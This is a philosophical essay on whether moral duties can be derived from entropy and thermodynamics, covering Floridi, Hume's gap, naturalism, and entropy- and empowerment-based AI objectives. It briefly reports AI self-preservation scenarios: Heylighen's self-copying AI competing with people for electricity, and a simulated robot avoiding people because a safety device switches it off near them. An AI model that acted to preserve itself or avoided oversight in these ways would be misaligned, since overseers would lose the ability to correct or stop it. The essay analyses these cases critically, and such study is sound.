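In 1956 Wiener sounded closer to Lindsay. Peacocke quotes him as writing that "our main obligation is to establish arbitrary enclaves of order and system". He called the enclaves arbitrary, so he was hardly claiming that physics selects them. A prison and a university are both enclaves of order, and people who accepted this obligation would still have to decide which to build.

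Wiener's earlier view also conflicts with Lindsay's picture of a fight. Wiener compared disorganization to St Augustine's devil, which is only an absence of good, rather than to the Manichaean devil, an opponent who bluffs and changes tactics. He thought nature was hard to understand but was not trying to defeat anyone.

### Floridi's entropy is not the physicist's

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi began to develop "information ethics" in the late 1990s. He argued that being (understood as information) and entropy are more fundamental to ethics than life and pain. He called the whole environment of informational things the "infosphere", which includes databases, programs and, in his broader use of the term, everything that exists. He held that each thing in it has at least a minimal moral claim.

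Brey (2008) lists the duties that follow: people ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, and they ought to prevent and remove it and help informational things and the infosphere as a whole to flourish.

Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or impoverishment of things. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he calls this "metaphysical entropy" and equates it with nothingness or non-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics* distinguish it from Wiener's entropy, which is the entropy of physics. The objection that a living person produces 0.34 joules per kelvin of entropy each second therefore doesn't affect Floridi's theory, but the second law doesn't support the theory either.

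In one version of the theory, Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, define entropy precisely, using an "entropy structure" that orders the possible states of a computer system from better to worse. An action is evil if it can move the system to a worse state. Suppose a virus deletes 20 files that somebody needs, while a clean-up program deletes 20 that no program can reach any longer. Both remove the same amount of data, but under this ordering the virus can count as evil and the clean-up as good.

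Floridi and Sanders say that the ordering contains a human value judgement, which is a strength because anyone who disagrees can dispute it. They are less convincing when they add that thermodynamics needs no such judgement because any increase in entropy there counts as bad. Physicists do not grade increases in entropy as good or bad. Ice melting in a drink raises entropy, and the person who put it there usually wants it to melt.

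Floridi's critics have mostly attacked the claim that everything has some moral worth. Capurro's *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* calls the infosphere "nothing but a Platonic phantasy". Brey finds no convincing argument that every existing thing has value in itself. He suggests that many lifeless things deserve respect because of what they mean or could mean to people. On this view, burning a family's only photograph of a dead child is wrong because of what it means to the family, while burning a blurred duplicate that nobody wants may not be wrong.

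Floridi devotes a chapter of his 2013 book to objections, including that the theory treats too many things as equals and that it goes against common sense. To the first, he can reply that a thing's basic moral claim is minimal and stronger claims can override it, so a surgeon may destroy a tumour to save a patient. But someone then has to decide how strong each claim is, because the duty to avoid entropy doesn't determine that.

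Floridi responds to the objection from common sense by pointing out that people accept surprising conclusions in other fields. They believe that the earth spins at 1,670 kilometres an hour and that whales are not fish, so he argues that they shouldn't reject an ethical theory merely because it is counterintuitive. He is right that intuition can be a poor guide in ethics, as it was for people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. But astronomers overruled intuition with measurements, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a stone has a moral claim. Floridi therefore needs a positive argument that it does, and readers may reasonably find that conclusion less certain than the intuition it is supposed to replace.

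### "Ethical entropy" in language models

The idea of entropy as harm has recently appeared in AI safety research. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) builds on a "Second Law of Intelligence" that Fadli had proposed the same year. Under this law, an AI system's "ethical entropy" tends to rise unless people keep doing "alignment work" to counteract it.

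The measure is the Shannon entropy of a model's behaviour. Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It has the same mathematical form as statistical entropy in physics, but it measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of categories and involves no heat or energy. To calculate it, Fadli gave a model a prompt and collected 100 responses. A smaller language model, trained on 1,500 examples that people had labelled, then sorted the responses into five categories:

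- helpful and aligned;
- helpful but misaligned, meaning that the response goes against the user's values or constraints;
- an appropriate refusal;
- an inappropriate refusal of a harmless request;
- off-topic.

If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of responses in each category, the score is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅).

The entropy is zero when all responses fall into the same category and reaches its maximum, ln 5 or about 1.61 nats, when all five categories are equally common.

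Fadli tested four families of models with 100 prompts, half about factual accuracy and half designed to provoke harmful answers. Models with less alignment training scored 0.70 on average, and those with more scored 0.12. He also reported that the less-aligned models' scores rose by about 0.013 per simulated step of interaction, while the others' scores stayed almost flat. He subtracted the second rate from the first and called the difference "effective alignment work".

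The gap between 0.70 and 0.12 is good evidence that the more heavily trained models behaved more consistently on these prompts. The comparison is rough for Claude and Gemini, because the companies had not released untrained versions and Fadli used earlier models instead.

The drift figures are much weaker. At 0.013 per step, a score would pass the maximum of 1.61 after about 124 steps, but the simulation ran for 1,000. In one of the paper's case studies, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 steps, which is about eighteen times slower. According to the methods section, the less-aligned models' rate of entropy production was also assumed to be constant. And the subtraction can't show that anyone is doing continuous work on the better-trained models, because a model that learned to behave consistently during training and then stayed the same would get the same result.

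A larger difficulty is that the formula ignores which category the responses are in. These hypothetical models show the effect:

| Responses to a prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| All helpful and aligned | 0 |
| All helpful but misaligned | 0 |
| 95% helpful and aligned, 5% helpful but misaligned | 0.20 |
| 5% helpful and aligned, 95% helpful but misaligned | 0.20 |
| Half helpful and aligned, half appropriate refusals | 0.69 |

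Fadli suggests that regulators could set a maximum score of 0.2. A model that gave harmful help every time would easily pass, while one that always behaved acceptably but split its responses evenly between safe help and polite refusal would fail, with a score almost the same as the average for the less-aligned models.

His proposed alarm has a similar fault, since it goes off whenever the score changes by more than 0.001, whether for better or worse. It takes 50 responses at a time, and the score is zero if they all fall into one category. If just one falls into another, the score is about 0.10, so chance would set the alarm off constantly.

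Annotators make the value judgement when they assign the labels. If a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, an annotator who thinks the request is harmless will label the refusal inappropriate, while one who worries about burglars will label it appropriate. Three annotators agreed closely on Fadli's examples, which shows that they applied the categories consistently, but people with different views about risk could be just as consistent and draw the line elsewhere. The scores also depend on the number of categories, much as the entropy of a gas depends on which variables a physicist chooses. They fell by 0.15 to 0.22 when Fadli used three categories instead of five.

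The score could still be useful as a measure of consistency, since a sudden change in a model's behaviour may be worth investigating. The percentage of responses in the two aligned categories would be a simpler measure of whether the behaviour is acceptable. It relies on the same human judgements, but it would distinguish a model that always helps safely from one that always does harm.

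## Can an "ought" follow from physics? The logical objections and the naturalists' replies

The annotators who label a language model's answers supply a value judgement that the entropy formula lacks. Ostwald, Solvay and Lindsay also brought in values that their physics did not contain. A more careful argument might still derive an "ought" from physics alone. Hume wrote that such a deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", but he did not prove it impossible, and the logician Arthur Prior later argued that an "ought" could be deduced from a factual premise about tea-drinking.

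### Prior's counterexample

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's gap in a 1949 book and then changed his mind. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, gave several valid arguments that seem to start from plain facts and end with an "ought". Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, simplifies one of them as follows:

- Tea is a common drink in England.
- So either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

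This is valid because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true. If the conclusion is a moral statement, Prior has derived it from a fact about tea. If it isn't, he can use it as a non-moral premise in another argument:

- Tea is not a common drink in England.
- Either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

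This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly moral. Whether the "either-or" statement counts as moral or non-moral, a valid argument seems to lead from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.

The same trick works with thermodynamics. "Heat flows from hot to cold" implies "either heat flows from hot to cold or everyone ought to burn more fuel", but this gives nobody a reason to burn more fuel. Pigden pointed out that the validity of such an argument doesn't depend on its moral words. The first tea argument is still valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", and nobody thinks we can learn anything about hedgehogs from facts about tea. He proved that, in general, if a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, replacing it with any other word of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid.

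Pigden's proof makes an exception for logical words such as "not" and "all", so he had to deny that "ought" is one of them. Many logicians disagree, because they study a logic of obligation and permission in which "ought" has fixed rules.

### Russell's barrier theorem

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, avoids this difficulty by defining a moral statement by what would make it false, whatever words it contains. She starts with a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Some are "superb", meaning everything in them is as it ought to be. "People ought to keep promises" is true if people keep promises in every superb world.

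Russell calls a statement normative if changing which worlds count as superb, while leaving everything that happens in every world the same, could turn it from true to false. "People ought to keep promises" is normative, because we could pick superb worlds in which people break them. "This engine gives off heat" is not, because the engine gives off heat whichever worlds are superb.

The theorem's proof considers an argument with true, non-normative premises and a normative conclusion. Changing which worlds are superb can't affect the truth of the premises, so if such a change makes the conclusion false, the argument is invalid. Non-normative premises therefore entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees it under every choice of superb worlds.

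Prior's first tea argument falls under the "unless" clause because, if tea-drinking is common in England, the "either-or" statement is true whatever anyone ought to do. His other argument is not a counterexample either. Its premises, taken together, are normative, since they can both be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Russell's definition also separates two senses of "waste". "This furnace wastes 40% of its fuel" can mean only that 40% of the energy doesn't reach the rooms its owner wants to heat, which isn't a normative claim because no change in what ought to happen could make it false. It can also mean that the owner ought to have prevented the loss, and only this second, normative claim supports the conclusion that someone has done wrong.

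### The duties that physics does settle

The "unless" clause allows a few real conclusions. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do the impossible. By this principle, thermodynamics can release people from obligations. For example, no engineer has a duty to get more work out of heat than the second law allows.

A physical law can also seem to impose an obligation. In Gillian Russell's logic, something is obligatory if it is true in all the "superb" possible worlds. Whatever is necessary is true in every possible world, so it is also obligatory. If the model includes only worlds that obey the second law of thermodynamics, it follows that total entropy ought not to decrease. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, used the inference from necessity to obligation as an objection to an earlier theorem by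 Russell and Restall.

This result is no use as a guide, though a believer in accelerating growth might welcome it. A person complies with it whether they insulate a house or burn it down. Sekatskaya (2026) notes in *Against Coercion* that people can break moral laws but not physical ones. A duty that nobody can fail to perform gives no basis for judging one possible action better than another.

### What the theorem assumes

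In Russell's proof, "ought" means true in all the superb worlds, and any non-empty set of worlds can count as superb. Someone who thinks agony is bad by its nature will object that worlds full of agony could never be superb. Russell can accept this as a claim about morality, because her proof concerns only what logic allows. Logic also allows "water is not H₂O", which chemists know to be false. Her theorem rules out deriving values from facts by logic alone, but it leaves open whether the facts determine the values in some other way.

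The theorem also doesn't make morality a matter of taste or support the view that moral statements are neither true nor false. In *Barriers to entailment* (2023), Russell argues that the case for Hume's gap is as strong as the case for similar, less controversial limits, such as that statements about the past don't entail statements about the future. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of her book, Pigden (2025) observes that nobody concludes from this last limit that statements about the future can't be true.

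Anyone who accepts the theorem can therefore still be an ethical naturalist. Pigden (1989) counts a statement such as "goodness is the same thing as happiness" as a moral premise. With that premise, a naturalist can argue validly from facts about happiness to conclusions about goodness, and the dispute is then over whether the premise is true.

### Moore's open question

The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that every premise of this kind is false. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tested any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether something that fits the definition is good. For example, "this is pleasant, but is it good?" is a sensible question. If "good" meant "pleasant", it would be as pointless as "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Moore concluded that the two words have different meanings.

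Thermodynamic definitions fail the same test. Someone who understands every word might well ask, "This economy obtains the most useful power it can, but is it good?" Moore also criticized attempts to derive ethics from evolution. He remarked that the "fittest" who survive are merely those fittest to survive, and need not be fit for any good purpose.

But Moore's test doesn't establish his larger conclusion, that goodness is a simple property outside the natural world, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was a sensible question in 1750, and the answer turned out to be yes. Moore's test therefore refutes the claim that "good" *means* "efficient", but goodness and efficiency could still be the same property, and investigation might show that they are.

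### Goodness as heat

From the 1980s, Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed this possibility into a theory called Cornell realism. They compared goodness to heat. People talked about heat for thousands of years before physicists identified it with molecular motion, which explained why hot things melt ice and burn fingers. In Boyd's version, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as health, friendship and cooperation, together with whatever makes them support one another.

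Boyd also explained how a word could refer to such a property before anyone understood it. On his account, "good" refers to the property that regulates how people use the word, just as molecular motion has always regulated the use of "hot". If people gradually stop calling slavery good as they learn what it does to the enslaved, this is evidence that human needs regulate the use of "good".

Boyd's argument is the best case for deriving values from facts, because it makes the bridge premise an empirical discovery. But it gives little support to deriving them from thermodynamics. Suppose a helicopter burns half a tonne of fuel to rescue a sailor, and on another day burns the same amount to carry an empty crate out to sea and back. Both flights produce about the same entropy, but people call only the rescue good, because of what happens to the sailor. If Boyd is right, research into goodness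 will mostly concern health, friendship and justice, and free energy will matter as one of the means to them.

*Moral Arguments* (1958), by the English philosopher Philippa Foot, gave naturalists another reason for confidence. Foot was replying to R. M. Hare, who thought that a person could hear all the evidence in a moral argument and still reject the conclusion. She asked how this was possible, since nobody imagines that a person could hear all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then ask why he should believe it is round.

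Her challenge is hard to dismiss when the evidence is that an action will cause a child agony, because someone who accepts this and sees no reason at all against the action seems to have missed something. But someone told only that a process will raise entropy can ask what is wrong with that without overlooking anything.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's account with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". When visitors from Earth discover the difference, they conclude that the word has another meaning there, so the two peoples have nothing to disagree about.

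On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame each other. But a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Suppose our use follows the consequences of actions, while theirs follows certain strict duties. We say it is right to tell a lie that saves five lives, and they say it is wrong. If Boyd's account of meaning were correct, the two groups would mean different things by "right", as in the case of water, and clarifying the meanings would end the dispute. Yet they seem to really disagree about whether to lie.

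Naturalists have replied that two groups can disagree about what to do even when their words refer to different properties. This reply is reasonable, and it leaves Cornell realism viable as a theory of what "good" refers to. But it also means that knowing what the word refers to doesn't settle what to do. We could know exactly which property our word refers to and which one theirs refers to, and still have to decide whether to tell the lie.

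The difficulty is greater for thermodynamics. Suppose "good" follows Howard Odum's standard, maximum power, on one planet and Ostwald's, efficiency, on another. The people on the first planet run their machines fast, and those on the second run theirs slowly to save fuel. The laws of physics are the same on both planets, and both peoples could understand them perfectly. Neither could learn from those laws that it had chosen the wrong standard.

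### Norms that come from staying alive

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed giving up the special moral sense of "ought" if people could manage it. She thought it was left over from an earlier conception of ethics that most people no longer held. Ordinary uses of the word would remain, such as "a tomato plant ought to have water". This statement seems to need no moral premise, because it follows from what the plant is and how it lives.

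Some philosophers and biologists have built on this idea. Unlike a stone, a living thing has needs. It dies unless it constantly repairs and replaces its own parts, so things can go well or badly for it. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, which isn't true of a river that dries up.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, gives this argument a thermodynamic basis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes living things as "autopoietic", meaning that they produce their own components. They stay alive only while low-entropy resources such as food flow in and high-entropy waste flows out. A flame also depends on such a flow, but natural selection has given organisms an internal drive to keep theirs going. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food, and an animal spits out a bitter berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen calls such mechanisms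 "vicarious selectors" because they reject a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the organism.

He moves towards values by sorting conditions into positive ones, which assist the organism's self-production, and negative ones, which hinder it. He then glosses these as "good" and "bad" and calls the distinction "the origin of value". This is a useful biological account of what is good *for* an organism, but it gives nobody else a reason to help that organism. Warm, dirty water is good for cholera bacteria, and a doctor can accept this and still kill them with antibiotics.

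A defender could answer that people are organisms too, so some of these norms are ours. They do explain why we value food and shelter. But a person who gives a kidney to a stranger acts against the body's self-maintenance, and few people would call that a mistake. A couple who decide not to have children aren't making a mistake either, even though natural selection works through reproduction. An organism that can reflect on its drives can ask which to follow, but it can't get the answer from the drives themselves.

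Heylighen derives his moral rules from Kant's categorical imperative and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from self-interest to universal principles, and not from fitness. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and traces wars and dictatorships to the instinct for dominance. He expects language models to acquire ethical values from human writing, because authors usually defend what their readers find acceptable. Treating what readers accept as ethical is a further value judgement, and a risky one, since many readers in 1750 found slavery acceptable.

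Heylighen thinks present language models have no drive to preserve themselves, but he ends by warning that AI systems selected for their ability to copy themselves might develop one and compete with people for electricity. They would then have values in the same sense that a bacterium does. He regards this as a danger to prevent, so he doesn't think a system's drive to maintain itself gives people a reason to help it.

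Sekatskaya considers a version of the evolutionary argument that would cover more than one species. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to move through water, and perhaps all intelligent social beings evolve similar rules because they all have to cooperate. A group whose members freely killed each other would probably die out, which may well explain why so many societies forbid murder within the group. But this argument makes the rule depend on the need to cooperate, and she asks why a superintelligent AI that no longer needed humans would keep it. She answers that it might if it had come to value human life for its own sake, but then survival would no longer be the reason for the rule.

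### Value as the best use of a limited resource

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, starts from scarcity instead of evolution. An agent has a fixed amount of some resource, such as energy, computing power or attention, and divides it among several activities. From assumptions that include diminishing returns, Qian derives the formula

value = k₁ ln e₁ + k₂ ln e₂ + …,

where e₁ is the amount of the resource spent on the first activity and k₁ is that activity's weight in the agent's goal. The best division is proportional to the weights. A charity with 100 hours to spend on feeding and teaching, and weights of 3 and 1, should spend 75 hours on feeding and 25 on teaching. If someone reverses the weights, the formula reverses the advice.

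The "ought" therefore enters through k. Qian is open about this, and describes value as relative to a goal, as motion is relative to a frame of reference. The logarithm also restricts the theory, and Qian accepts that it does not cover all-or-nothing goals. For example, to people who need to cross a river, half the materials for a bridge are worth much less than half as much as the bridge.

Qian also proposes a "Second Law of Value", which is structurally analogous to thermodynamics but doesn't follow from it. An agent that bets its resources according to inaccurate beliefs ends up with less than it could have. Suppose one of two outcomes happens 80% of the time, and a bet on the right outcome pays double. If an agent bets 80% of its resources on the likelier outcome and 20% on the other, its resources grow by about 21% a round in the long run. If an overconfident agent splits them 99 to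 1 instead, they shrink by about 21% a round.

Qian calls this loss "misalignment", but it measures only how far the agent's beliefs are from the truth. A poisoner who knows exactly how much arsenic is fatal has no such loss. The experiments have the same limitation. Across 42 combinations of language models and tasks, growth on new questions closely followed how much information a model's answers carried about the correct ones. This is good evidence about capability, but the relationship would hold equally well for a model that was accurately picking out victims for a fraud.

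The paper's own "is/ought asymmetry" concerns how agents change over time. Beliefs can move towards the truth, and prices towards the level at which supply meets demand. Goals have no such target because, as Qian puts it, "reality contains no fact about what ought to be valued". They change only when somebody controls them or when the environment rewards some goals more than others.

For a group of agents, Qian writes this as an equation whose solution is

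average goal = k* + Vg/γ.

Here k* is the goal that whoever is in charge wants the agents to have, V is how much the agents' goals vary, g is the direction in which the environment rewards a change of goals, and γ is the strength of control. If k* is a weight of 0.5 on some activity and Vg is 0.1, the agents' average weight settles at 0.6 when γ is 1 and at 0.55 when γ is 2. Stronger control brings the agents closer to k*, whether k* is a cure for malaria or a monopoly on grain. In tests on advanced language models, the agents' goals did not stay varied enough for the formula to apply, and Qian no longer offers it as a description of real systems.

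The asymmetry expresses Hume's gap clearly, but it doesn't prove that the gap exists. Goals have no target in the world in these equations because Qian left one out, and a moral realist would put one in. Sekatskaya compares objective moral truths, if there are any, to theorems that humans and machines could discover independently. The equations can't rule out this possibility, but they do show that someone who starts from resource limits alone has to get the goals from elsewhere.

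### Missing premises and bad premises

Russell's theorem separates the thermodynamic arguments that are invalid as stated from those that are valid but depend on a doubtful premise.

| Argument | Premise that leads to "ought" | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay: availability of energy always declines, so people should create order | None stated | Logic |
| Verdon: physics favours growth, so people should speed it up | None stated, apart from the metaphor of the universe's "will" | Logic |
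| Ostwald: free energy is limited and irreplaceable, so people should not waste it | None stated | Logic |
| Odum: certain rules help the system survive, so people should follow them | "System survival makes right" | The premise |
| Floridi: destruction impoverishes the world, so people should prevent it | Everything that exists has some moral worth | The premise, if it fails |
| Ostwald, as Neuber reads him: less waste makes people happier, so they should waste less | People want to be happy | The factual claim about waste, which is often false |

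Lindsay can make his argument valid by adding the premise that order is worth having, and Verdon can do the same by adding that people should assist whatever physics favours. The logical objection then no longer applies, but both premises are false. Ice is more orderly than water, yet nobody has a duty to freeze lakes. Physics favours the rusting of bridges, and people are right to prevent it by painting them.

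Odum's premise has the same weakness, although he stated it openly. If survival makes right, a state that survives a famine by letting a minority starve has done nothing wrong. Floridi's premise is harder to dismiss because no comparable example shows it to be false, but it still lacks a convincing argument.

Ostwald's warning about coal becomes a strong argument if he adds a better premise, that people should not leave their descendants without fuel when they could avoid it. Most people would accept that premise, and the thermodynamic fact that nobody can burn the same coal twice makes it urgent.

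## AI objectives that keep options open: causal entropy and empowerment

One reason to leave coal to later generations is that they could use it for almost any purpose. A similar idea might help with AI, since a system without an agreed goal could still try to keep many possible futures open. Von Foerster proposed such a rule for people, quoted in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017): "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

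Researchers have turned the idea of keeping options open into two objectives, both defined without reference to what anyone wants. Causal entropy, which comes from thermodynamics, measures how varied a system's future paths are. Empowerment, which comes from information theory, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later.

### A force towards more futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more arrangements when coiled than when straight. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and write it as F = T ∇S, where T is temperature and ∇S is the direction and steepness of the rise in entropy.

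Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, kept this equation but counted future paths instead of present arrangements:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), with S_c = −k × (sum of p ln p over all paths).

- X₀ is the system's present state, where the slope ∇S_c is taken.
- τ is the time horizon, or how far ahead the paths run.
- p is the probability of each path from a starting state X.
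- S_c is the causal path entropy, which is high when many different paths are about equally likely.
- T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. It is a number the experimenter chooses, and no thermometer could measure it.

For a simple example, suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells takes two steps, each to the left or right with equal probability, but always turns back at an end wall. With k set to 1, the path entropy is as follows:

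| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

The entropy rises towards the middle, so the force pushes the walker there.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, the causal entropic force moved a particle to the centre of a box. In the second, a pole hung from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and balanced it. An upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so more futures are open to it than to a hanging one.

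The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence, though nobody had programmed a solution to either test as a goal. In one, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. Under the force, the large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which released the one inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on the same string. The two discs lined up and pushed down together, which brought a third disc within reach of both.

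These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle, roughly a second for a metre-long pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer designed the puzzles themselves, choosing masses and drag that made pushing together far more effective than pushing alone.

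The science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out that the particles had no physical reason to obey this force, because the researchers had imposed it. Unlike a stretched rubber band, which contracts without help, a real cart does not balance its pole to keep its options open. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that evolution might favour organisms that behave as if the force acted on them. That may be true, but the force would then be a model of successful behaviour rather than a new law of physics.

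### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the formula gives no force in these simulations if time advances in discrete steps. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on the size of the random disturbance. Wissner-Gross and Freer used disturbances of the same size everywhere, so the total is the same for every starting point.

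The corridor shows how this can happen. The walker's entropy was lower near the walls only because the walker had no random choice when it was next to one. Suppose it instead stays put whenever a step would take it into a wall. Every step now has two equally likely results, so every cell has four equally likely two-step paths and an entropy of 1.39. Because the entropy is the same in every cell, the force is zero. Kappen made the same point about the simulations, where objects bounce off the walls without losing energy.

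If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite. Measuring how far the motion departs from a reference motion avoids this, but Kappen noted that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified one. He allowed that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not those for the particle or the pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that such behaviour maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

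The simulated pole did swing up, so something in the program must have produced a slope, but if Kappen is right, the published formula does not show what it was. Anyone giving an AI system this objective would have to choose a reference motion or decide which variables to leave out, and the system's behaviour could depend on that choice.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's next n actions as the message and its later state, or what its sensors then detect, as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information the actions could carry about the later state:

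empowerment = maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)].

H is Shannon entropy in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The subtraction removes the entropy that the agent does not control. If a die lands at random whatever the agent does, the outcome has 2.58 bits of entropy, but the agent has no empowerment over it.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why empowerment is defined as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to the same result. If it picks actions uniformly at random, they carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the result. But the agent can choose between two distinct results, and the maximum correctly gives 1 bit.

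Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make clear in *Empowerment* that the maximum is only a way of scoring a state. An agent that maximizes empowerment does not have to try all its options. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, which may value being able to jump but will not jump if the fall would leave it unable to act.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. From an open cell it can reach five cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

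The preferred cell can change with the horizon. Compare the centre of a closed room, three cells by three, with a corner of a very large hall:

| Steps ahead | Centre of small room | Corner of large hall | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | Room |
| 2 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | Room |
| 3 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits | Hall |
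| 10 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 66 cells, 6.04 bits | Hall |

The score also depends on which variables the state includes. Suppose a panel in the corner lets the agent switch one of four lamps instead of moving. If the state records only the agent's position, the corner still scores 1.58 bits and an open cell is better. If it also records the lamps, the corner has seven possible results and scores 2.81 bits, so the agent should stay there.

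The sensor's resolution can also reverse the ranking of the two cells. If a single dimmer that is now off and has 99 other settings replaces the lamps, a sensor that detects only "on" and "off" gives the corner four results, or 2 bits, which is less than the open cell's 2.32 bits. A sensor that distinguishes every setting gives the corner 102 results, or 6.67 bits.

Researchers in the field acknowledge that these are choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a mathematical "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which proposes measuring empowerment per joule, calculates it for a given horizon, resolution and energy use.

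With suitable choices, empowerment produces impressive behaviour from very little instruction. Salge and Polani report that simulated agents maximizing it have balanced pendulums and a bicycle. These agents also avoid destruction without a separate penalty, because a broken agent has zero empowerment.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Robots find it hard to apply words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed three kinds of empowerment as rough substitutes:

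- *Human empowerment*, from a person's actions to that person's sensors, stands in for protecting people.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, stands in for obedience. It is high when the robot stays within the person's influence and responds reliably.
- *Robot empowerment*, from the robot's actions to its own sensors, stands in for self-preservation.

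In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but can't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in front of the beam, but only if the person is close enough to walk past. In an earlier computer game that used similar measures, a companion character facing two enemies first saved itself and then rescued the player.

By contrast, a robot that maximizes only its own empowerment can have a reason to avoid people. In another simulation, a safety device designed to protect people switched the robot off whenever it came close to someone, so its empowerment there fell to zero. The companion in the game likewise kept out of the player's line of fire until its programmers made it assume that the player would not kill it.

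Salge and Polani did not claim that their proposal was a complete ethics for robots. They called the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the robot looks, the central free parameter. They noted that laws such as environmental rules restrict people now to prevent damage later. A robot that looks three steps ahead would account for the restriction but not the damage. They also wrote that the choice of human sensors affects which human abilities the robot will protect.

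The three measures also need weights. Suppose one action would leave the person with 4 bits of empowerment and the robot with none, while another would leave each with 3. With equal weights, the second action scores higher, 6 to 4. If the person's bits count four times as much as the robot's, the first scores higher, 16 to 15. Salge and Polani conjectured that a long enough horizon might remove the need for weights, because a robot would preserve itself to help people later. That would work only for robots whose survival helps people.

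### Assistants that try to empower their users

Later researchers built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the variety of final states a person could reach. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues found a way to learn a related measure in larger environments.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to a language model that suggests code. Such models often write a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The method trains the model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

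To do this, Ellis and colleagues took programs that people had written, cut each one off at a random point, and had a language model estimate the probability of what came next. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation with a probability above 2^(−η), where η is a number they choose. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the cumulative probabilities are 0.9, 0.81, 0.41 and 0.12. The assistant therefore learns to write two pieces before stopping if η = 1, and three if η = 2.

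In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. In tests with a language model simulating the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary training on examples.

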